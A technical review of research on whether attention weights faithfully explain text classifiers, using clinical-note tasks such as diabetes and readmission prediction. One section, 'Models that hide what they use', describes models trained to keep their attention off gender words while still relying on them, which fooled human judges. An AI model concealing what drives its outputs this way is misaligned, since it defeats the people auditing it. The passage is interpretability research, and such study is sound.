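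Later work cast more doubt on rank correlation as a test. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) compared attention with five newer explanation methods on general English text. With an LSTM classifying movie reviews, the five methods agreed well with one another (τ from 0.56 to 0.94) and poorly with attention (0.20 to 0.25). Jain and Wallace had found much the same. With a small transformer, however, most of the five methods hardly agreed with one another. Excluding two pairs of methods that share much of their computation, τ was between 0.07 and 0.14, while attention, combined across the transformer's layers, scored between 0.13 and 0.25 against the same methods. Low agreement with these methods is therefore little reason to fault attention.

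Neely and colleagues also show a sentence for which the methods highlighted roughly the same words but had an average τ of 0.01. They recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a more basic reason for caution, which is that many explanation methods calculate different quantities, so it would be surprising if they agreed.

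The correlation test is therefore the weaker half of the case against attention. It provides some evidence with LSTMs, where other explanation methods agree with each other but not with attention, and very little with transformers. The second half of the case does not depend on another explanation method being right.

### Changing the weights and keeping the text

Jain and Wallace next asked whether the prediction would have been different if the model had attended to other words. Their first way of finding out was to shuffle the attention weights. They kept the encoder's vectors as they were, assigned the existing weights to positions at random, and calculated a new prediction. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change:

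$$\Delta \hat{y}^{\,med} = \underset{p = 1, \dots, 100}{\text{median}} \; \text{TVD}\left(\hat{y}(\alpha^{p}),\, \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\right)$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the original set of weights and $\alpha^p$ is the *p*-th shuffled set. In the three-word note there are only six possible arrangements, and they give probabilities from 60% to 89%, so here it matters a good deal which word gets which weight. In the trained models it often mattered very little. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had a large share of the attention, so that a heatmap would have seemed to explain the prediction, and yet shuffling the weights barely changed the output.

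Mohankumar and colleagues offer an explanation. Because the weights sum to one, we can write the weighted sum as the plain average of the vectors, $\bar{h}$, plus a correction:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t (h_t - \bar{h})$$

The weights affect only the correction. If all the vectors are nearly the same, the correction is small whatever the weights are. To measure how similar the vectors are, the team took the cosine similarity between each vector and the average vector, and averaged the results over the text. The LSTM's vectors scored 0.61 on the diabetes dataset and 0.46 on the anemia dataset, compared with about 0.02 on both for vectors pointing in random directions. Each position in an LSTM may come to hold something like a summary of the note, in which case it matters less which position the model draws on.

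The second method was a deliberate search for misleading weights, which Jain and Wallace call adversarial attention. They looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that still left the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form:

$$\underset{\tilde{\alpha}}{\text{maximize}} \;\; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\left(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}),\, \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\right) \le \epsilon$$

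For classification they set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, so a probability of 74% could move only to 73% or 75%. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha_{1,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{1,t}}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha_{2,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{2,t}}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_{1,t} + \alpha_{2,t}}{2}$$

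The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both. The full search looks for several alternative sets of weights at once and also rewards them for differing from one another.

Such weights are easy to find for the three-word note. If "discharged" has a weight of 0, "alone" 0.356 and "furosemide" 0.644, the weighted sum is still 1.07 and the prediction is still 74%, but the heatmap is darkest on "furosemide", which has no effect of its own on the output. The divergence from the original weights is 0.35, about half the maximum. The search has far more options with a real discharge summary, because it can adjust nearly 2,000 weights and has to match only one probability.

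On most datasets, Jain and Wallace found, for a large number of texts, alternative attention weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative movie review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the predicted probability was 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so neither heatmap should count as the reason. Texts in which one word had most of the attention were only slightly harder to manipulate.

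Two features of the test make the results look somewhat worse for attention than they are. First, the sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1, so when a prediction is confident, a real change in the weighted sum may barely change the probability. If the sum rises by 0.7 from −4.6, the probability goes from 1% to 2%, whereas the same rise from 0 takes it from 50% to 67%. Second, the model's own attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace mention this, and it is the main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Jain and Wallace also accept that a text may contain several adequate reasons for a prediction, so an alternative heatmap may show another good reason without discrediting the first, though they would still want the model to highlight all of them.

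### The diabetes exception

The results were different for one of the medical tasks, predicting diabetes. When the LSTM predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the adversarial search could find only weights fairly similar to the originals. When the LSTM predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the note indicate diabetes with high precision, and that the predicted probability drops when those words don't get enough attention.

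In a second invented example, a long note mentions diabetes once. The vector at that position has a push of 10 on the output, every other position has a push of −3, and the model gives the mention an attention weight of 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so the predicted probability is 99%. Moving all the weight to other positions lowers the sum to −3 and the probability to 5%. In a note that never mentions diabetes, every position has a push of −3, so any set of weights gives 5%. That prediction comes from the absence of any mention of diabetes, which no highlighted word can show, so a heatmap of this note would only look like an explanation.

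Jain and Wallace call the diabetes result an exception to the rule and mention nothing similar for anemia. The exception may matter more in medical coding than in their other tasks. Coders work from documented diagnoses, so a note will often name the condition outright, and coding software would normally display highlights for the codes it predicts, not for the thousands it rejects. The positive diabetes cases most resemble that situation. But one code doesn't establish how the others behave. The test also shows only that the prediction depends on which position gets the weight, not that it depends on the word there.

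The exception also casts more doubt on the correlation test. The attention weights demonstrably mattered in positive diabetes cases, yet these cases had the lowest rank correlations of the four medical groups, 0.38 with both gradients and leave-one-out scores.

### Five prediction tasks on clinical notes

Diabetes and anemia are diagnoses that a note may state directly. Clinicians also want predictions about what will happen to a patient, where no single phrase gives the answer. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on tasks of this kind, using two collections of records. From MIMIC-III they took three tasks:

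- readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care;
- death within a year;
- phenotyping, meaning here the prediction of which of 25 common acute-care conditions a patient had.

The other collection covered 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacement surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. For these patients, the model had to predict whether complications would lead to readmission within 30 days, with hip and knee patients treated as separate tasks.

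The correlations between attention and gradients were similar to the earlier ones. Average τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for the projection encoder. The gap was widest for phenotyping, where τ was 0.24 with the LSTM and 0.89 with the projection encoder on the same notes and labels. How closely attention agrees with gradients depends a great deal on what the encoder does before attention is applied.

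Jain and colleagues then shuffled the attention weights and searched for adversarial ones. In a large majority of cases, the predictions did not change with the LSTM, convolutional or projection encoder. In one MIMIC-III note, the relevant words included "respiratory failure", "tracheostomy" and "tracheobronchomalacia" (a weakness of the airway walls). Very different weights over this note changed the prediction only from 0.694 to 0.699.

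Surprisingly, the projection encoder's predictions also stayed about the same under large changes to its attention weights, even though its vectors don't mix words and its weights agree fairly well with gradients. Mixing by the encoder therefore can't be the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that most of these patients did not have the outcome in question. Only 15% of the readmission test set were readmitted, and 8% of the knee patients had complications. Many predictions would therefore resemble the negative diabetes cases, with no strong evidence that the weights could highlight or leave out. Risk can also depend on dozens of small signs spread over a long record, so that many different selections of words give about the same answer. If so, a heatmap with a few dark words gives a false picture of how the model reached its prediction, even if each of those words had some effect.

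### Replacing learned weights with log-odds scores

Jain and colleagues also tried replacing the learned attention weights with weights from a much simpler model. They trained a logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word *w* in the vocabulary a single coefficient, $\beta_w$. The coefficient is a log-odds score. It shows how much the word raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome, and its meaning is clear because the model just adds the scores up. The team took the absolute value for the word at each position, $w_t$, and applied a softmax:

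$$\alpha_t^{LO} = \frac{e^{|\beta_{w_t}|}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{|\beta_{w_j}|}}$$

These weights ignore context. "Pneumonia" gets the same score in "treated for pneumonia" as in "no sign of pneumonia". The team used them in two ways. In the first, they trained an LSTM with ordinary attention and swapped in the log-odds weights only when testing it. In the second, they trained the LSTM with the fixed log-odds weights from the start, so that it never learned any attention weights of its own. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each version:

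| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned attention | Log-odds weights swapped in at test | Log-odds weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
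| Phenotyping | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention made the LSTM much more accurate on every task. For death within a year, it raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.83. The weights are therefore useful to the model, and only their value as explanations of its predictions is in dispute. Logistic regression reached 0.82 on the same task and was about as good as the LSTM with attention on all the others. A hospital that wants an interpretable model for these tasks could use logistic regression and read its coefficients, with almost no loss of accuracy.

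Swapping in the log-odds weights at test time did little harm on four of the five tasks, although the model had been trained with different weights. The log-odds weights were often very different from the learned ones. For one patient with a brain tumor, the two sets of weights gave predictions of 0.798 and 0.800, so a doctor looking at the two heatmaps would get different explanations of nearly the same prediction.

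However, the swap lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative about performance when the outcome is rare, from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping. The learned weights evidently contributed something on those tasks that the log-odds weights could not. The log-odds weights will also favor informative words, because the logistic regression learned them from the same outcomes. The experiment shows that more than one sensible set of weights can support similar performance, which makes it hard to justify presenting any one set as the only reason for a prediction, but it doesn't show that the learned weights pick out the wrong words.

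Training with log-odds weights throughout gave results close to those of learned attention, and slightly better results for surgical complications. The origin of these weights is known, but they still wouldn't fully explain the prediction, because the LSTM combines information from different words before the weights are applied.

### Erasing the items with the most attention

All of these experiments move weight from some positions to others. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed it. They set the weight of a chosen item to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to one. If the erased item is *i*, every other weight becomes

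$$\alpha_t' = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

They did not change the encoder's vectors, so the test covers only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the final step, not whether those vectors correspond to the input words at their positions. They consider this the minimum standard that attention should meet. Their texts were product, restaurant and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten possible classes. Some models used attention over words and others over sentences, much like the two-level coding model that Baumel's team built for discharge summaries.

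Erasing the item with the most attention nearly always affected the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two items usually had similar weights. This favors attention, but the effect was often tiny, even when the top item had far more weight than the random one. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, erasing the top sentence left the predicted class unchanged for more than 84% of texts on every dataset, although these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

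Serrano and Smith then erased items one after another, in order of attention, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks items well, this should happen quickly. They compared it with three other orders: random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the simple yes-or-no model from earlier, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \alpha_t} = \hat{y}(1 - \hat{y}) \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

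The factor $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})$ is the same for every position, so ordering by gradient is the same as ordering by $\theta \cdot h_t$, the effect of each vector on the output before attention weighting. The experiment therefore compares three orderings: by attention weight, by $\theta \cdot h_t$, and by their product, which is each position's contribution to the output.

Attention usually beat the random order but often did worse than the other two orders. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. The attention weights in the three-word note were misleading because they left out the push, and these erasure results suggest that the push is often the more informative factor in trained models as well.

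The encoder made a large difference here too. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their prediction until a very large share of the items had been removed. Models with convolutional encoders changed their prediction sooner, and models with no encoder changed it soonest. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with projection encoders, and it suggests that attention weights deserve more confidence as explanations in a coding model like CAML, with its short convolutional window, than in one built on an LSTM.

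A prediction can stay the same after an item is erased even if the model used that item, because other parts of the text may carry the same information. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. A discharge summary is at least as repetitive. It might mention diabetes in the history, the medication list and the final diagnoses, so that erasing any one mention would not change the prediction. Serrano and Smith also note that they tested only classification and the final attention layer, and that many of their tests count only changes in the top class. They did not use clinical text. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

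In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small generative language models' attention to function words and punctuation by 16–24%, expecting the models to make better use of earlier text. Two models showed no effect, one seemed to get slightly worse, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Some of these results come from only two runs, and the team confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances. The experiment is very different from clinical classification, but it is another case in which changing a model's attention had little effect on its behavior.

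### Models that hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to place very little attention on certain words while still relying on them. The resulting heatmaps show weights that the model itself computes, which avoids the complaint about artificial weights.

One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The team selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM placed half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." and reached 96.4% accuracy. Without those words, accuracy fell to 93.3%. The retrained LSTM placed less than 0.1% of its attention on them but had the same 96.4% accuracy, so it must still have used gender. On a movie review task, retraining lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 77% to about 61%, though a larger transformer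 lost almost none.

The team then showed heatmaps from the biography models to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions from the ordinary model and for none from the retrained one. They trusted the misleading heatmaps nearly as much as the originals, rating them 2.67 and 3.00 out of 4 on average. Three readers is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly. A hospital that wanted to know whether a model used patients' race or insurance status could not safely rely on attention weights to find out.

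Few developers of clinical models would deliberately train a model to mislead, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces heatmaps like these. But it weakens the argument that a word with a weight near zero did not affect the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues trained another LSTM to identify the gender of the person in a biography, where pronouns alone determined the right answer. After the misleading training, they set the attention on the pronouns to zero, and the model still got over 99% of the answers right, because the LSTM had already passed the information to neighboring positions. In a model with no encoder to do this, accuracy fell to about 50%. That model had compensated for the low weights by making the pronouns' vectors much larger. A low weight on a word therefore doesn't show that the prediction was made without using it, at least in a model that mixes information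 between words.

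## The reply that the answer depends on the model and the test

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace's paper the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention weights as explanations, but do not claim that the weights always explain predictions. Wiegreffe knew the clinical side of the question as a co-author of CAML, the coding model whose snippets a physician had rated. They accepted the earlier paper's correlation results, which later work has made look weaker, and concentrated on its experiments with altered weights.

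### Weights that no trained model produced

The altered weights that moved most of the highlighting in the three-word note to "furosemide" did not come from an attention layer. A trained layer computes the weights for every note with the same parameters, which it learned together with the rest of the model. To give "furosemide" more weight than "alone" in this note, training would have to change those shared parameters, which would also shift the weights in thousands of other notes and might ruin the predictions there.

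Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text. They showed that such weights exist for individual texts, but not that a single model could produce them for every text and still predict well. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary models, so it was hard to judge how unusual the alternatives were. They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM models, using the same diabetes and anemia notes along with reviews and news.

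### Equal weights and different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the model needs attention by retraining the LSTM with the same fixed weight at every position. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. On two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped those tasks because there is little point in interpreting weights the model doesn't need.

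Attention therefore helps on both medical tasks, and more on diabetes. But this result is about average performance, so it gives no reason to trust the highlighting over any particular note. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reports a similar check on models that classify brain signals. Fixing the weights to be equal changed mean performance by at most 0.36 points in six comparisons. The learned weights were already nearly equal, so a heatmap would have shown almost no variation.

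Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight LSTMs from different random seeds and compared their attention weights with those of the original model. For notes without the diabetes code, the weights varied a great deal from seed to seed, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those notes less surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not discuss the anemia results of this test.

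A clinician could reasonably worry about the diabetes result. If retraining on the same records can change the highlighting for no medical reason, the highlighting partly reflects chance.

### Giving the weights to a simpler classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the LSTM's attention weights in a much simpler classifier, which transforms each word without using the words around it. They fixed each note's weights before training the rest of the classifier. For comparison, they also tried equal weights and weights that the classifier learned itself.

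| Weights used in the simple classifier | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |

The LSTM's weights worked best on both tasks. They evidently contain information that another model can use about which words matter for the diagnosis, so they are not arbitrary. The diabetes result is more convincing. On anemia there was little room for improvement, because 802 of the 1,262 test notes were chronic cases and a classifier that always answered "chronic" would have an F1 of 0.78.

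This still does not establish faithfulness, because a word can be useful to the second classifier even if the LSTM did not rely on it. The LSTM also processed the whole note before computing the weights, so the weights may have passed on some information from context.

### Training a whole model to disagree

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for the kind of alternative they thought Jain and Wallace should have sought, a complete model with an attention layer of its own. They trained this adversary to match the original model's predictions while attending to different positions:

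$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. The subscript *a* stands for the adversary and *b* for the original (base) model. TVD is the change in the predicted probability, as before, and KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards disagreement between the weights. The table shows some of the results. It gives the difference in weights as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed about 0.69.

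| Task | λ | F1 | Average change in probability | Average divergence of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Anemia | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| Anemia | 0.002 | 0.895 | 0.068 | 0.666 |

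So models with quite different attention weights and nearly the same predictions do exist. On diabetes, an adversary could reach a divergence of 0.409 with no loss of F1, but at 0.646 its F1 had dropped to 0.690. On anemia, it could reach 0.576 with no loss. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, though much less easy than the separate searches had suggested. In one film review, Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

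The diabetes averages mostly describe patients without the code, who outnumber those with it four to one. For patients with diabetes, the adversary's predictions got worse as soon as its attention weights moved away from the original ones. This fits the exception that Jain and Wallace found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried the adversary's weights in the simple classifier. On diabetes, F1 was 0.503, compared with 0.753 for the original LSTM's weights. They take this as evidence that the original weights had captured real information that the adversary's had lost. However, they used the adversary trained with a λ of 0.001, which was already worse at predicting diabetes than the original model. The adversary with a λ of 0.0002 would have been a fairer choice because it predicted as well as the original.

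On anemia, the adversary's weights were as useful to another classifier as the original ones, with an F1 of 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few telling words in those notes, which kept the adversary closer to the original than on the other tasks. Even so, this is the best evidence in their paper for Jain and Wallace's side, because the adversary is a complete model for a clinical task that is as accurate as the original and has very different but equally useful weights.

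### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that people use attention weights as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so the existence of another set of weights does not make the first set false or meaningless.

The reply is correct that alternative attention weights don't change what the model did. Other weights could have produced the same 74% for the three-word note, just as 7 + 5 and 10 + 2 both make 12, but the model did not use them. The alternative does rule out the stronger claim that the model predicted 74% *because* it attended to one word rather than another. A clinician who sees a single dark highlight will probably assume that this stronger claim is true.

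The strength of Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument depends on the kind of explanation one wants. They say that if a plausible account is enough, Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique set of weights is misplaced, and the right test is to ask people. If the aim is to understand how the model gets from words to a prediction, they accept the demand as reasonable, and they caution anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

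The view that attention is "an explanation" remains popular. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts it for a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and supports it by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the predictions change. This check is sensible because even a lack of rival explanations would not show that the model had used the highlighted text.

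### How the encoder separates weights from words

Even the model's own attention weights apply to vectors that may each hold information from many words. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) attributes much of this problem to how the models are trained. A classifier is trained only to predict the right label, so its LSTM doesn't have to keep the vector at "furosemide" similar to the word's own embedding, and can replace information about the word with anything that helps the prediction.

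They added a second goal to training that concerns individual words. One version, called tying, penalizes the distance between each position's vector, $h_t$, and the original vector for its word, $e_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tying} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version selects 15% of the words at random, hides most of them, and makes the model predict the originals from context. Tutek and Šnajder then replaced the trained models' attention weights with equal or shuffled ones and measured F1 again. These are the anemia results for additive attention:

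| Training | Learned weights | Equal weights swapped in | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.924 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| With tying | 0.913 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| With hidden-word prediction | 0.897 | 0.547 | 0.520 |

Both versions made the predictions depend more on the learned weights but slightly reduced accuracy. Attaching each word's original vector to its LSTM vector barely increased this dependence.

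Even the ordinary model lost over 0.2 in F1 when its attention weights were made equal after training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model lost only 0.04, because they trained it with equal weights from the start and it could learn to do without attention. Their test shows whether the *task* needs attention, while swapping the weights after training shows whether a particular trained model depends on them. On diabetes, every swap reduced F1 to zero, meaning the model no longer identified any patient with the code. Tutek and Šnajder left diabetes out of their table for this reason, but the result is strong evidence that this model depended on its original weights.

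To find out why swapping the attention weights has little effect on other models' answers, they passed each position's vector through the final layer separately. In an ordinary model reading a film review, nearly every position gave about the same probability as the whole review, so almost any set of weights would have given the same answer. With tying, the probabilities for neutral words moved back toward 50%. The vectors also kept more information about their own words. On anemia, mutual information, which measures this, rose from 3.71 to 4.24 with tying and to 4.02 with hidden-word prediction.

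Even if a prediction changes when the weights change, this doesn't prove that the highlighted words caused it. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge this, calling their method "by no means foolproof". Their working definition of faithfulness also relies on a human reader to decide which words are relevant, so it is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder are also skeptical of the trained adversary. An adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes may be pushed toward the same patterns in the data, and a large divergence could mean either a misleading set of weights or another good one.

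Small design choices can also matter. With the software's default starting values, dot-product attention always ended up uniform, and only different starting values fixed this. In preliminary experiments, adding layers to the LSTM made predictions less sensitive to the attention weights. Shuffling those weights lowered F1 on film reviews by 13.4 points with one layer and by 1.4 with three.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared five encoders on five datasets, including the anemia notes. They deleted words in order of attention, highest first, until the predicted class changed. On average, this took 41% of the words with an encoder that treats words separately, 45% with a convolutional encoder, and 56% to 59% with the two recurrent encoders and the transformer BERT. Some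 encoders may tolerate more deletion whichever words are removed, so attention may not account for the whole gap. Still, the order matches what Serrano and Smith found, and it suggests that attention may be a less faithful explanation for newer medical-coding models, which have replaced CAML's convolutional encoder with LSTMs and transformers.

The kind of attention also matters. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether the vectors with the most attention also contain the most information about the model's output. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a version of Kendall's τ that gives the top ranks more influence. Averaged over encoders and datasets, τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. An LSTM with additive attention scored highest, at 0.92,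 which seems to contradict the poor results for LSTMs elsewhere.

The two findings are compatible, because Wen and colleagues compare weights with vectors and don't trace the vectors back to words. An LSTM's attention weights can therefore show which vectors are informative without showing which words in the note matter. Their results for Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary are consistent with this. Its weights were very different from the original ones, yet τ fell by only 0.05 on diabetes and 0.02 on anemia. Both sets of weights apparently favored informative vectors, but at different places in the text. Wen and colleagues also pooled positions of the same rank across the test set, so their result describes a general tendency and doesn't show that any single heatmap is reliable.

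### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights have no sign, whichever encoder the model uses, so they don't show whether a phrase counted for or against a prediction. If a model predicts pneumonia despite giving a high weight to "lungs clear", highlighting by weight will mark that phrase as if it supported the prediction.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of mistake occurs. For each input, they removed the item with the most attention and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If confidence rose, they counted a violation, because the supposed main reason for the prediction had apparently counted against it. This happened in 31% of restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each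 weight by its gradient, which, unlike the weight, can be negative, reduced the rates to between 2% and 6%.

None of this data was clinical, and the test can misjudge a word's contribution. In the three-word note, deleting "discharged" would count as a violation even though the word contributed positively, because most of its weight shifts to "alone" and raises the probability. Some of the violations may have arisen this way. But Liu and colleagues found that ordinary removal scores were about the same for explanations with and without violations, so those scores can't reliably catch the problem. A coding tool that highlights negated findings as support for a code could score well on comprehensiveness.

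### Comparing the formulas

Most of this debate rests on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead worked out what different explanation methods calculate for a small transformer with one layer. With a single attention mechanism, its output before the final yes-or-no decision is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t \, p_t, \qquad p_t = W_\ell W_v e_t$$

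where $e_t$ is the vector for the word at position *t*, $W_v$ turns it into a value vector, and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. The number $p_t$ plays the same part as the "push" in the three-word example. The gradient with respect to the word's vector is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{p_t - f}{\sqrt{d}} \, W_k^\top q \right]$$

Here $q$ is the query, $W_k$ produces the keys, and $d$ is the length of each key. The first term in the brackets is the word's direct effect through its value, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, attention and gradients will often be correlated in a model this simple. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

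Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, which removes the second term and leaves a bracket that is the same for every word. Multiplying a word's simplified gradient by its vector gives $\alpha_t p_t$, the word's contribution.

LIME fits its simple model to predictions for altered texts, in which a placeholder replaces random sets of words. For a word that occurs once in a long text, Lopardo and colleagues show that its LIME score is approximately

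$$\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t \, p_t - \alpha'_t \, p'_t\right)$$

where the primes refer to the placeholder at the same position. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with that of a neutral substitute. If a word has no push, as with "furosemide", its attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. A heatmap of attention weights would still show it.

The derivation assumes one layer with no further nonlinear steps. For LIME, it also assumes a long text in which no word repeats, though in the team's experiments the LIME formula still matched well when words did repeat. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME reveal more than attention weights alone, although they consider no existing method entirely satisfactory.

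### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, had already asked why anyone should defend attention as an explanation when other methods measure the importance of words. They argue that the goal in most papers in the debate is to find which words mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful answer. Gradient-based and similar methods were designed for this purpose and usually follow the whole path from word to output, while attention weights describe only one point on it. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since one could use the gradients instead.

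They distinguish sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the word affected this prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector, as in the calculation above, gives a measure of saliency.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is hard to rebut for the models most often used in this debate. Computing a gradient takes about one line of code and one backward pass for each predicted medical code, which is still manageable for a discharge summary. But the alternatives to attention have their own problems. Deleting words can create text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. No list of word scores can fully describe a model in which words interact. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping a reader work faster.

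They also mention an objection that text classification was the wrong task for testing attention, because the performance of translation models drops far more when their weights are made equal. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found a similar difference within a small transformer. Equal weights reduced its accuracy from 0.871 to 0.770 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 0.890 to 0.879 on film reviews. This may justify attention for some uses, but not for models that predict codes or outcomes from a note, because those are text classifiers.

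Cost has become a better argument for attention as models have grown. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, point out that gradients require considerable extra computation and memory in large language models, and that deletion tests require many runs. They agree that averaging all of a transformer's attention weights is unreliable. Instead, they give each attention mechanism its own coefficient:

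$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h, i}$$

$A_{\ell h,i}$ is the attention from mechanism *h* in layer $\ell$ to part *i* of the input while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random parts of many training inputs and record how the probability of the answer changes. Because the coefficients are fitted to the results of these deletions, the method does not have to assume that attention is faithful. Once they are learned, explaining a new answer requires no deletions. The scores performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every example. A model the size of ClinicalBERT would need 144 coefficients, though the method was tested on models that generate text, not on clinical classifiers.

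*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to find the source of each statement in a clinical summary. On radiology reports, with the language model Qwen3-8B, the method reached an F1 of 92 out of 100 for identifying the right source text. Asking the model to cite its own sources, or comparing the texts for similarity, mostly gave scores in the low 30s. But a statement in a summary usually comes from a particular passage, whereas a prediction of death within a year may depend on small signs throughout the record. The score also measures only whether attention finds the correct source, and the model may not have used that source.

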